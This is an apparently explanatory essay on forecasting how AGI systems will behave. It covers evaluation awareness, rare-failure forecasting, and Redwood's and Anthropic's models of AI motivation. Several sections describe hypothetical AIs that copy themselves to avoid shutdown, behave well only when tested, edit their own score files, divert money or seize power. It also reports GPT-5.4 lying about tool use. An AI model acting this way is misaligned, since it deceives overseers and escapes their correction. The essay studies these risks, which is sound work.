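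Some predictions about the purchasing AGI therefore need far more support than others. Keeping a spare supplier costs little and helps with almost any purchasing goal, so the furniture maker can expect it while knowing fairly little about the AGI's goal. The furniture maker would need much more evidence to predict that the AGI will secretly copy itself to another firm's computers so that nobody can switch it off. The evidence would have to show that the AGI's goal extends beyond its present job, that copying itself would serve that goal better than the alternatives, and that the AGI has no other values strong enough to stop it.

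## Predicting new behaviour from observed behaviour

The furniture maker could try to learn what its purchasing AGI wants by watching it buy timber. People routinely explain what someone does by attributing beliefs and desires to them, then use these to predict what the person will do next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance and argued that it works on other systems too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believes that cold makes food scarce. Someone who describes the bear this way can guess how it will respond to a changing climate without knowing anything about its brain.

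The guess may be wrong, because other beliefs could explain the same behaviour. Perhaps the bear acts as if short days make food scarce. Both descriptions fit every cold, dark winter so far, but they predict different behaviour in a warm, dark one. This problem is called underdetermination, which means that several hypotheses fit all the available evidence but make different predictions about new cases.

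Goals are even harder to infer when we don't know how well an agent pursues them. If the purchasing AGI keeps buying expensive oak, it may want oak, or it may want low costs and be bad at comparing prices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's goals from its way of planning, even if we observe the agent in every environment. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some wrong explanations are about as simple as the true one, and relying on them would lead to very bad results. The paper concludes that we need further assumptions, which we can't get from observation alone.

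### A limit on what behaviour reveals

Bellot, Richens and Everitt make strong assumptions about the agent's goals and competence, and ask how much uncertainty is left. There are three main assumptions:

1. *The agent has a causal world model.* This is a set of equations describing how each variable depends on others and on hidden factors. It also implies what would happen if someone intervened and set a variable to a new value. The agent only has to behave as if it had such a model.
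2. *The agent is optimal by that model.* It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own model. Utility lies between 0 and 1, and the forecaster can observe it, which avoids the problem that any behaviour maximises some utility function.
3. *The agent is grounded in its training environment.* For every decision it could make there, its model gives the correct probabilities of what would follow. This may be reasonable for a system that learned by trial and error in that environment.

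A forecaster with enough data can predict how such an agent will behave in its training environment. Prediction becomes difficult when someone changes the environment, because world models that give the same predictions for the training environment can give different predictions for the changed one.

The preference gap between decisions *d* and *d\** is the expected utility of *d* minus that of *d\**, both calculated with the agent's own world model of the new environment. It lies between −1 and 1. The forecaster can rule out *d\** if some other decision has a positive gap over it in every world model that fits the observations. An agent is weakly predictable if the forecaster can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if all but one can be ruled out. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the dangerous decision is among those ruled out.

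### Two world models for one medical AI

In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. A patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels, 0 or 1, and affects whether the treatment works. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works at each level. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1.

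There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can observe a patient's type. The table shows which treatments would work for each type according to two possible world models.

| Patient type | Natural level | In training, both models | Level fixed at 1, first model | Level fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | 0 | B only | Neither | A only |
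| 3 | 0 | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B only | A only |
| Success rate | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

The two models fit everything that happens in training equally well. But once the second drug fixes blood pressure, an AI with the first model will choose B, and an AI with the second model will choose A. No amount of further data from the same environment would show which model the AI has.

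We can work out how far apart the possible models are. Types 1 and 4 already have blood pressure at level 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them. Among these patients, B works for both types and A only for type 4, which gives B a lead of 0.2 across the whole population. The other 60% of patients never had level 1 in training, so the AI might believe anything about how they would respond. In the worst case for B, it believes that A would work for all of them and B for none:

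Lowest possible lead of B over A = 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

In the worst case for A, the AI believes the opposite:

Lowest possible lead of A over B = −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8

A bound of −0.4 means that some world model fits all the evidence and makes the AI prefer A by 0.4. The forecaster could rule out A only if B's lowest possible lead were above zero. Both bounds are negative, so the forecaster can't rule out either treatment, and the AI is not even weakly predictable.

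The observations narrow the range of B's lead from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. More of this range is positive than negative, but that doesn't make B the more likely choice. To calculate how likely B is, the forecaster would need to know the probability of each world model, which the theorem doesn't provide.

The general condition has the same structure. When the AI has no other information about the patient, the forecaster can rule out *d\** if and only if some other decision *d* satisfies

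P_d(z) × E_d[Y | z] > P_d\*(z) × E_d\*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d\*(z)

Here z is the value that the intervention will impose, P_d(z) is how often z occurred naturally in training under decision *d*, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. On the left side we assume that *d* fails in every case that training did not cover, and on the right side that *d\** succeeds in all of them.

Suppose 70% of patients had naturally been at level 1, and among them B worked for everyone and A for half. The left side for B would be 0.70 and the right side for A would be 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65. B's lowest possible lead would be 0.05, so the forecaster could rule out A. With only two treatments, that would leave B, so the AI would also be strongly predictable. How well we can predict an agent under new conditions therefore depends partly on how often those conditions occurred in its training.

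### More environments and unspecified changes

Training in several environments can make an agent more predictable. Suppose the furniture maker wants to know whether its AGI will order early if a rail strike coincides with a timber shortage. In this invented example, the two coincide in 10% of ordinary weeks, and in those weeks ordering early avoids delays 90% of the time and ordering as usual 30% of the time. The lead of ordering early over ordering as usual could then be as low as 0.09 − (0.03 + 0.90) = −0.84, so neither choice can be ruled out.

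Suppose the AGI has also trained in an environment where developers always impose a strike, and a shortage occurs in 80% of weeks. If the success rates are the same, the lowest possible lead becomes 0.72 − (0.24 + 0.20) = 0.28. The firm can then predict that an AGI trying to avoid delays will order early. Bellot and colleagues prove that combining such environments gives tighter bounds by letting the forecaster use the most informative environment for each decision.

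These calculations require the forecaster to know exactly what will change. At the other extreme, the AI might learn that something about blood pressure works differently in a new hospital, without learning what. It could then believe anything about the change, so the lowest possible preference gap is −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever the AI did in training. The forecaster therefore can't rule out any decision.

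Partial information helps somewhat. Suppose the AI knows that the new hospital treats older patients, 90% of whom have blood pressure at level 1, compared with 40% in training. B's lead can then be no lower than −0.55, although A's lower bound remains −1. Many of the changes people worry about with AGI are poorly specified in this way. For example, "the firm gives the AGI much more authority" doesn't specify which suppliers, workers and rivals would respond, or how.

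Some of an AI's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, even in the training environment. One example is whether the AI believes that a patient would have done just as well had they belonged to a different social group, which is one definition of a fair decision. Bellot and colleagues prove that any observed behaviour is compatible with the AI believing this. We therefore can't infer from behaviour that an AI means to be unfair, or that it is even close to being fair by its own beliefs.

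### When the assumptions are only roughly true

Real systems have somewhat inaccurate beliefs and may pursue something slightly different from what their developers measure. The paper recalculates the bounds for the second drug under weaker assumptions:

| Assumption about the medical AI | Lowest lead of B | Lowest lead of A |
|---|---|---|
| Exact beliefs about training, and the goal that developers measure | −0.40 | −0.80 |
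| Beliefs about training that may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| A goal of its own, which counts at least 90% of real successes as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| A goal with no known relation to real success | −1 | −1 |

Small errors in the AI's beliefs widen the bounds only slightly. But if the forecaster knows nothing about the AI's goal, its observed behaviour provides no information about what it will do under the new conditions.

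Bellot and colleagues relax the assumption of optimality by supposing that the agent reliably avoids a decision only if an alternative is better by more than some margin λ. The forecaster can then rule out a decision only if the lowest possible lead of an alternative is above λ, instead of above zero. In the hospital where 70% of patients were at level 1, B's lead over A could be as small as 0.05. If the AI might overlook differences of up to 0.1, the forecaster could no longer rule out A. This weaker assumption allows for an agent that is careless about close calls, but not for one that makes large, systematic mistakes. With that kind of agent, the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe arises again.

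*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that one can recover an approximate model of the environment from the choices of an imperfect agent, if the agent can pursue many different goals. For instance, a tester could offer the agent pairs of goals whose relative difficulty depends on how often a supplier delivers on time. The point at which the agent switches from one goal to the other shows how reliable it considers the supplier. The recovered model is more accurate if the agent is closer to optimal or can achieve goals with more steps.

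That proof assumes that the agent is reasonably good at every goal up to a certain length. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that this is unrealistic and prove that an imperfect agent of a certain simple kind will do arbitrarily badly, compared with the best possible agent, at some sufficiently long goal. They instead test one event at a time. If the agent fails at most a fraction δ as often as it could have succeeded on goals of up to n steps that depend on an event with probability P, the recovered probability is wrong by at most

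1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For n = 49 and P = 0.5, this is 0.01 for a perfect agent and about 0.044 for one with δ = 0.1. So a forecaster can learn quite precisely what a fallible agent believes about the things it handles well. But the tester confirms a belief by comparing it with the true probability, which they must already know. The method also assumes that the agent can observe the whole environment, but the two medical models differ because of a hidden trait of the patients.

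### Rare behaviour in large deployments

Developers usually want to know how often a model will misbehave. They can estimate this without a guarantee that covers every possible world model, by running the model many times and assuming that future users will make similar requests. But a test of 1,000 requests can easily miss behaviour that appears once in a million, which would occur a thousand times a day in a service with a billion daily requests.

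*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic and its collaborators, addresses this by measuring probabilities instead of counting failures. A model may refuse a harmful request each time a tester tries it and still have a one-in-10,000 chance of complying. The paper calls this chance the request's elicitation probability. The highest elicitation probability in a set of requests tends to rise in a regular way as the set grows, so researchers can extrapolate it to larger sets.

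To illustrate the extrapolation, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many requests, the exponent shrank in size by a third, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1 in 60. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

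They tested the method on several versions of Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, 72% were, and the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The method is useful as a warning system, but a tenfold error is large when someone has to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

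Jones and colleagues also forecast behaviour more relevant to concerns about AGI. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 when no instructions in the test sample had made the bad answer the more likely one. However, choosing an answer about avoiding shutdown is different from acting to avoid it, and the researchers caution that behaviour on open-ended tasks may differ.

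In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measure the probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would need if they ran the original model repeatedly. They sample from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct mathematically for the alteration. Their results also show that a single try can be very misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they sampled its most likely answer once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

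Ordinary rewording can greatly change these probabilities. For one request to the model Phi-4, the chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings. After measuring 30% of a pool of 7,725 rewordings, Angell and colleagues could still forecast the worst case among requests they had not used. But they had divided the pool at random, so the two parts resembled each other. Neither team tested its forecasts on new kinds of request, which users who want harmful answers will look for.

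### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can make test requests more realistic by taking them from actual users. OpenAI researchers described such "production evaluations" in December 2025, and a larger study followed in 2026. In that study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an existing model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader counted how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used these rates as forecasts and compared them with the rates after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series.

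Replaying conversations was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, 13 rates of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, replaying was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

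Two kinds of misbehaviour show how much the accuracy varied. The figures are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first case, replaying conversations predicted a threefold increase almost exactly. In the second, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 21 and got the direction of the change wrong. Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between their simulation and the live service. They estimate that no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had matched the service perfectly.

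The record is less independent than it looks. The team's first GPT-5.4 forecasts, made before the model's release in March 2026, were not significantly better than either comparison method. The team improved the simulation and then revised the forecasts in April, before looking at the results. After seeing the results, it corrected errors in the comparison methods. The April forecasts are still a fair test of the method, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

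Replaying old conversations can reveal unexpected misbehaviour if it is common enough. The team reports that doing so would have revealed the calculator trick before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to use it. However, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, thinks some failures will inevitably appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, and analyses users' reactions to find them after release.

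An AGI that acts in the world is harder to simulate than one that only answers questions. The furniture maker could not replay last month's negotiations exactly, because suppliers would respond to whatever the new AGI did. It also could not let an untested AGI sign real contracts just to find out whether it would sign bad ones. For coding tasks, the OpenAI team used a second AI to imitate the responses of other software. When the second AI had access to the original code and records, an AI judge did about as well as chance at picking the real version. Suppliers are probably much harder to imitate than software.

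### When a model recognises a test

All these forecasts assume that a model will behave in use as it does in tests. That assumption may be wrong if the model recognises that it is being tested. An AGI might behave well only during tests in order to pass them. A model may also have learned, without any intent to deceive, to answer exam-like questions more carefully than ordinary ones.

Tests can reveal much less about an AGI's future behaviour if it recognises them as tests. Suppose the furniture maker stages 1,000 offers of a bribe and its AGI refuses them all. If the AGI can't tell these from real offers, the firm can be 95% confident that the AGI would accept fewer than about 0.3% of real ones. But if it recognises 99% of the offers as tests, only ten refusals are informative about what it does when it believes an offer is real, and the firm usually wouldn't know which ten. With ten refusals,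 the firm can be 95% confident only that the AGI would accept no more than 26% of the offers it believes are real.

Current models can often tell tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of each set of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. This is good evidence that replayed conversations look real to GPT-5.2. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5.2 behaves differently in the traditional tests, since a model can have an ability without using it.

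More direct evidence comes from what models write while reasoning. GPT-5.2 mentioned being under evaluation in 26.8% of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals), but in only 0.018% of real conversations. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that such awareness had already affected the results of some alignment tests. It had earlier reduced covert actions by its reasoning model o3 from 13% to 0.4% in tests, but warned that the model's growing ability to recognise tests might partly explain the drop. Forecasters therefore can't assume that covert actions would be equally rare in real use.

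A model may also recognise a test without its output showing this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied differed enough between test prompts and real ones for a simple classifier to tell them apart better than chance. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was aligned, because the model's outputs referred to being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

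Recognising a test doesn't always have the same effect on a model's behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that the effect depends on what kind of test the model thinks it is taking, so developers should report awareness of each kind separately instead of only trying to reduce the total. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, separates the ability to detect a test from any resulting change in behaviour. A forecaster therefore can't correct a test result by a fixed amount whenever a model notices the test.

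Some developers now check whether models notice they are being tested by comparing tests with real use. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the language model Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in ordinary use. The exception was a test of attempts to trick it into breaking its rules, where noticing the attempt may be desirable. This check is reassuring only to the extent that Beam writes down what it notices. A more capable model might also detect small flaws in a simulation that today's models miss.

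Developers can test a system by replaying ordinary conversations, but they have no records of an AGI controlling a company or a power grid. To test how an AGI would behave with that much control, they would have to invent a situation, which the AGI might recognise as a test, or give it real control, which could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

### Systems that nobody has built yet

These forecasts were about models that the forecasters could run. Forecasts about a future AGI have to rely on its resemblance to earlier systems, because nobody can run it yet.

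The OpenAI data cover single steps between similar models. Overall, GPT-5.2's behaviour rates predicted GPT-5.4's about as well as running GPT-5.4 did. But lying about tools tripled, and between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 the rate of extremist content rose about eighteenfold from a very low level. The calculator trick was new in GPT-5.1, so nobody could have extrapolated it from GPT-5's behaviour.

The uncertainty grows with each release. If a rate can double or halve each time, after five releases it could be anywhere between 1/32 and 32 times its present value. The models in the study were all chatbots from one company, released within about seven months. An AGI might differ from them in its training, its abilities and how people use it.

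The theorem about the medical AI can be applied to a system that hasn't been built, because its condition depends only on the training environment and the utility that the agent maximises. In the hospital where 70% of patients were at level 1, doctors could use a trial of the two treatments to calculate, before anyone built the agent, that any optimal, grounded agent that wanted patients to recover would choose B once the second drug fixed their blood pressure. They would still need a reason to believe that training would produce an agent with that goal.

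## Predicting motivations from the training process

A forecaster who cannot observe an AGI's goals can still infer something about them from how it is trained. Developers typically run a system on many tasks, score what it does and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, a method known as reinforcement learning (RL). Someone who knows what the developers scored can rule out many goals, because a system with those goals would have scored badly, but several very different goals usually remain possible.

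### Goals that fit the rewards

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In a well-known early example, researchers trained an agent to open chests in a maze. Each chest needed a key, and the training mazes had many chests and few keys, so it always made sense to pick up every key. In new mazes with many keys and few chests, the agent's skills still worked, but it kept collecting keys it had no use for, as if it valued them for their own sake.

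*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the "training-compatible goal set" as all the goals consistent with the training rewards. The paper assumes that a trained agent learns a goal from this set, and proves that the agent is then likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. Because training rules out some goals, this partly answers Thorstad's objection that the earlier theorems treat an AGI's goals as random. However, a goal can fit the rewards even if training would hardly ever produce it, so the forecaster also needs to know how likely each goal in the set is.

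### The behavioural selection model

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research has a model of how this happens, which it calls the behavioural selection model. It works in four steps:

1. An AI system contains many patterns of cognition, such as a habit of haggling or a desire for high scores. Each has some influence on what the system does.
2. Each pattern causes some behaviour.
3. Training strengthens the patterns behind high-scoring behaviour and weakens the others. Developers select again when they test systems and decide which to release.
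4. The patterns with the most influence after release are therefore the ones whose behaviour was best at getting them selected.

Suppose a habit of comparing three suppliers starts with 1% of the influence over the purchasing AGI's orders, and a habit of taking the first offer starts with 99%. If each round of training multiplies the odds in favour of comparing by 1.1, that habit will have over 99% of the influence after 100 rounds. Real training is messier, but even in this simple version, training can't select between two patterns that cause the same behaviour. Both get the same score, so the odds between them stay where they started.

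Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* sorts motivations by their place in a causal graph, which links what a system does now to the influence its motivations will have later. For the purchasing AGI, a simplified version looks like this:

good, cheap orders → high score → reinforcement → influence after release → long-term consequences

Three kinds of motivation would lead to nearly the best possible scores:

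- *Fitness-seekers* want influence after release, or something just before it in the chain, such as a high score.
- *Schemers* want something that their influence would help bring about, such as control of the timber trade in twenty years. They earn high scores as a means to it.
- *Kludges* are combinations of motivations that come earlier in the chain. An AGI might like low prices, dislike late deliveries and insist on complete paperwork, and these might add up to high scores even if it cares nothing about scores.

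An AGI that simply wants to serve the firm could also score well, as long as the graders reward only good service.

### Three systems that train alike

Imagine three versions of the purchasing AGI, one with each kind of motivation. In training, a grader checks the price, delivery and paperwork of every order. All three buy good timber cheaply and keep complete records, so nobody can tell them apart from their orders. Their behaviour could then differ in situations that training did not cover:

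| New situation | Fitness-seeker that wants high scores | Schemer that wants to control the timber trade | Kludge of purchasing habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can edit the file that determines its score | Edits the file | Leaves the file alone if an edit might expose it | Probably leaves the file alone, since none of its habits concern it |
| It can secretly move the firm's money to an account of its own | Has no reason to, unless this would raise its score | Moves the money if it expects to get away with it | Pays the usual invoices |
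| Developers honestly offer it the maximum score for misbehaving, though they may then withdraw it from use | Accepts | Refuses, so that it stays in use | Hard to predict |

The fitness-seeker's behaviour is less certain than the table suggests, because it may be unclear what a system that wants high scores will do when nobody is scoring it. Redwood Research thinks it may act as though it is still in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't. Alternatively, its other motivations may take over once it believes training has ended, which could make its behaviour better or worse depending on what they are.

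Redwood calls the offer in the last row an "honest test". A system that cares only about its current score should accept, even if doing so prevents its release. But it may not believe the offer, since developers could interrupt it and train it to behave differently.

Some invented numbers show how much, and how little, a refusal would tell the furniture maker:

| Motivation | Probability before the offer | Chance of refusing | Probability after a refusal |
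|---|---|---|---|
| Kludge | 50% | 80% | 62% |
| Fitness-seeker | 30% | 20% | 9% |
| Schemer | 20% | 95% | 29% |

The refusal is good evidence against a fitness-seeker that wants high scores, but it also raises the probability that the system is a schemer. Redwood worries about a similar effect when developers retrain a system until they no longer see misbehaviour, which may leave them with an "influence-seeker", a fitness-seeker that will give up a high score to keep its influence. An influence-seeker would also refuse the offer. Unlike a schemer, it cares about the near future, such as staying in use this year. But it might still seize power if it became capable enough, because nobody could then remove it.

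Developers could avoid some of this by keeping certain tests out of training. But if those tests keep revealing misaligned systems, a company in a race has to either release one anyway, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind.

### What decides between motivations with equal scores

Redwood calls the other considerations that favour one motivation over another "implicit priors", and simplicity is one of them. A fitness-seeker has a single goal that applies to every task, so training may reinforce that goal on every task, whereas it reinforces a dislike of late deliveries only when deliveries matter. A schemer has a single goal too, but it must also believe that high scores are worth having only while they serve its long-term plan. If that belief never changes the schemer's behaviour in training, the belief may fade, leaving a fitness-seeker.

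It is unclear how much a single goal simplifies what the AGI must learn. An AGI that wants a high score must still learn what oak should cost and which suppliers deliver late, as it would if it wanted anything else. Once it has learned this, the desire for a high score may add little, so a kludge could be just as easy to learn. As Redwood acknowledges, the argument that unused thoughts fade is also limited because it counts against influence-seekers too. In training, they rarely need to seek influence except by getting high scores.

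So the three-way split depends on judgements from outside the model. Redwood says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all. It mentions inoculation prompting as one way to help well-intentioned systems compete. Developers using this method explicitly ask for an undesirable behaviour during training, so a system can cheat because it was asked to, without necessarily becoming inclined to cheat in general.

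*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues from selection that AI will be submissive and flatter its users, with no desire to dominate them. Natural selection made organisms selfish because they had to survive and reproduce, but people select AI for being useful. The paper seems right about which behaviour people select for, but a scheming AI would also be useful and agreeable for as long as that kept it in use. The conclusion therefore needs a further argument that submissive behaviour in training comes from a submissive motivation.

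The model also barely covers what happens when an AI thinks about its own goals. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, one of the model's creators calls this its most important omission. Redwood expects that fitness-seeking may not survive much reflection. A desire for a high score today gives an AI little reason to preserve that desire, so even a weak long-term goal could gradually replace it. It also isn't clear what "a high score" would mean to an AGI that fully controlled its own scoring.

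### The persona account

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, gives a more specific account for AI assistants built on large language models. On this account, training an assistant selects among characters that the model has learned from text.

In the first stage, pre-training, a language model learns to predict how text continues. To continue a story in which David wants the job his ex-colleague Linda has applied for, it has to represent what each of them wants and believes. It learns to simulate many such characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and AIs. In post-training, developers reward the answers they want from an assistant. On the persona account, this mostly refines one character, the Assistant, and people can predict much of what the system does by asking what that character is like.

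To predict the effect of a training example, we ask what sort of person would give the response in it. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that person, even in ways the example does not show.

The selection model alone does not predict this. Suppose developers train the purchasing AGI to keep the firm's maximum price secret. When a supplier asks for it, one version learns to answer, falsely, that it doesn't know, and another learns to answer that it can't disclose it. If both versions get the same prices, they get the same score, so the selection model gives no reason to expect them to treat the furniture maker differently. The persona account predicts that the first version will also be more willing to lie to the furniture maker, because it has learned to be the sort of character who lies.

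It also explains why inoculation prompting might work. Marks and colleagues compare the technique to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praising a child for actual bullying teaches the child to bully. The behaviour may look much the same in both cases, but it suggests a different character.

Two further predictions concern traits that nobody rewarded. One is that an AI's bad motives will be familiar human ones, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, because it draws them from human writing. The other is that stories can change an assistant's behaviour. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when researchers train a model further on stories about human characters, the Assistant can take on the characters' traits.

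The two models are usually compatible. Selection explains which behaviour survives, and personas help explain which motivation probably lies behind it. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse the characters an AI already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals. In the earlier example, motivations that fit a familiar character are therefore more likely from the start. The two models make different predictions when high scores require something that no familiar character would do.

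### How much a persona explains

Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an AI assistant's behaviour comes from the Assistant character. At one extreme, the language model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. At the other, the model is an alien agent (AI researchers often call it a "shoggoth") that plays the Assistant only while this serves its own goals. On the second view, someone could understand the Assistant perfectly and still be surprised by what the system does.

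An intermediate possibility is that the model learns when to switch between characters. Suppose one character, Alice, knows about events up to 2025, and another, Bob, knows about nothing after 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to play Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system would mislead people even though neither character lies, so a forecaster who looked only for dishonest characters would miss the problem.

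A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model* questioned how much the account predicts, arguing that its supporters could have explained the opposite results equally well. For example, models that learn to write insecure code sometimes become hostile in general, which supporters attribute to malicious people writing such code. If the models had stayed friendly, supporters could have said that most people who write insecure code are just bad programmers.

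One of the account's authors replied that the code in question looked malicious, and that what matters is whether hostility becomes more common. Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary programmers is malicious, but one in 100 of those who write this kind of code is. The account then predicts ten times as much hostility, even though 99% of answers stay friendly. So it can predict that hostility will increase, but people seldom know such proportions well enough to predict by how much. The critic is also right that predictions made in advance would be worth more than explanations after the fact.

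Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour very unlike any person or character would count against their account. But they attribute some strange behaviour, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the limits of the underlying model. This is often reasonable, since an author who can't do arithmetic can't write a convincing mathematician. Unless people agree beforehand on which mistakes to attribute to such limits, though, almost any evidence could be made to fit the account. The available characters also include the paperclip-obsessed AIs of fiction, so a persona-like AI need not be human-like.

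More RL could weaken the persona account. RL can produce superhuman chess programs without any human examples, so those programs have no human characters to draw on. In the *AI 2027* scenario, training on long tasks gradually distorts the assistant's character. Its idea of honesty loosens to allow convenient phrasing, and goals it first pursued to be helpful become goals in their own right. The forum post *how does reinforcement learning affect models* argues that the persona account fails completely under strong RL, because models' written reasoning can become less readable and less human. This evidence is suggestive, but Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their account predicts readable reasoning at all, because the model might treat the reasoning as a private calculation and not as the Assistant's thoughts.

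Developers greatly expanded post-training in 2025, but Marks and colleagues' intuition is that their account did not become any less useful that year. They still expect more post-training to create more opportunities for goals that belong to no persona, and think their account could become much less useful.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the account for current models but expects it to fail for superintelligence. No training text describes how a real superintelligence behaved, so a model would have to extrapolate from lesser characters. It would do this through training very unlike the way people grow up, and the essay argues that its values would differ from the ones humans would reach by learning and reflecting. A commenter replied that a system would mostly keep the motivations it already had, including any bad ones it had hidden, rather than suddenly notice that it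 was superintelligent and start guessing how to behave.

The problem is smaller for an AGI of roughly human ability, because human writing describes many people about that capable. But such an AGI could still face situations that no person has faced, such as negotiating for thousands of firms at once.

### Whether present systems are evidence about AGI

All these predictions assume that AGI will be developed from present techniques, but the selection model assumes less continuity than the persona account. The persona account applies only if AGI learns its characters from human text. The selection model requires only that developers reinforce and keep systems based on how they behave, which could still be true of a very different design.

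Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, studies the possibility that AGI will work more like a brain than like a language model. Such an AGI would learn continually from its own experience, and a built-in reward function would play the part of innate drives such as hunger and curiosity. Its motivations would depend heavily on that reward function and on how it learned. Developers could still select among such systems, but the personas of today's language models would be a poor guide to them.

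Some sceptics go further and argue that today's models provide almost no evidence about AGI. They worry about the abilities to plan over long periods, to deceive, and to set aside learned values in pursuit of a goal. Humans have these abilities, and the sceptics regard humans as the only known example of general intelligence. They see no reason to expect language models and AGI to be alike in other ways just because both are called "AI".

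The sceptics' opponents reply that nobody has ever seen the systems the sceptics describe. The analogy with humans can also support a different conclusion, because most people care about others and have not tried to destroy the world. An analogy is informative when the same mechanism produces the result in both cases. For example, engineers can use an electrical circuit to predict how a spring will move because similar equations govern both. The sceptics would have to show which mechanism humans and AGI share, and why it produces ruthless planning but not concern for others.

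This is a good test, and evidence from language models has to pass it too. A finding about today's assistants applies to AGI only if its cause will also be present in AGI. If an assistant became less honest because it learned a dishonest character from text, we should expect the same of an AGI that learns from text and undergoes similar post-training. The finding would be weak evidence about an AGI that learned from its own experience in the way Byrnes describes.

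Those who rely on present systems to predict future ones should become less confident if the most capable systems start to learn mainly without human text. They should also reconsider if motivations change abruptly as systems become more capable while training methods stay much the same. Such a change would suggest that capability itself affects motivation in a way that neither the selection model nor the persona account captures.

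It is harder to say what would change the sceptics' minds. Some hold that evidence about language models cannot settle the question until people can study an actual AGI or have a formal theory of how one thinks. This position is consistent, but it means that the evidence might come only after someone has built the system the sceptics are worried about. The argument was also easier to make when GPT-4 was the leading model. If the researchers who told Cybernews that AGI already exists are right, people can study one now.

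People could test the sceptics' view sooner if it predicted gradual change. As systems handle longer and more varied work, they should pursue the same goals across more situations and set aside their trained values more often. If far more capable systems don't show this pattern, even in situations where it would help them, sceptics should lose confidence in the analogy with humans. If they do, proponents of the persona account will need to explain convincingly where those goals came from.

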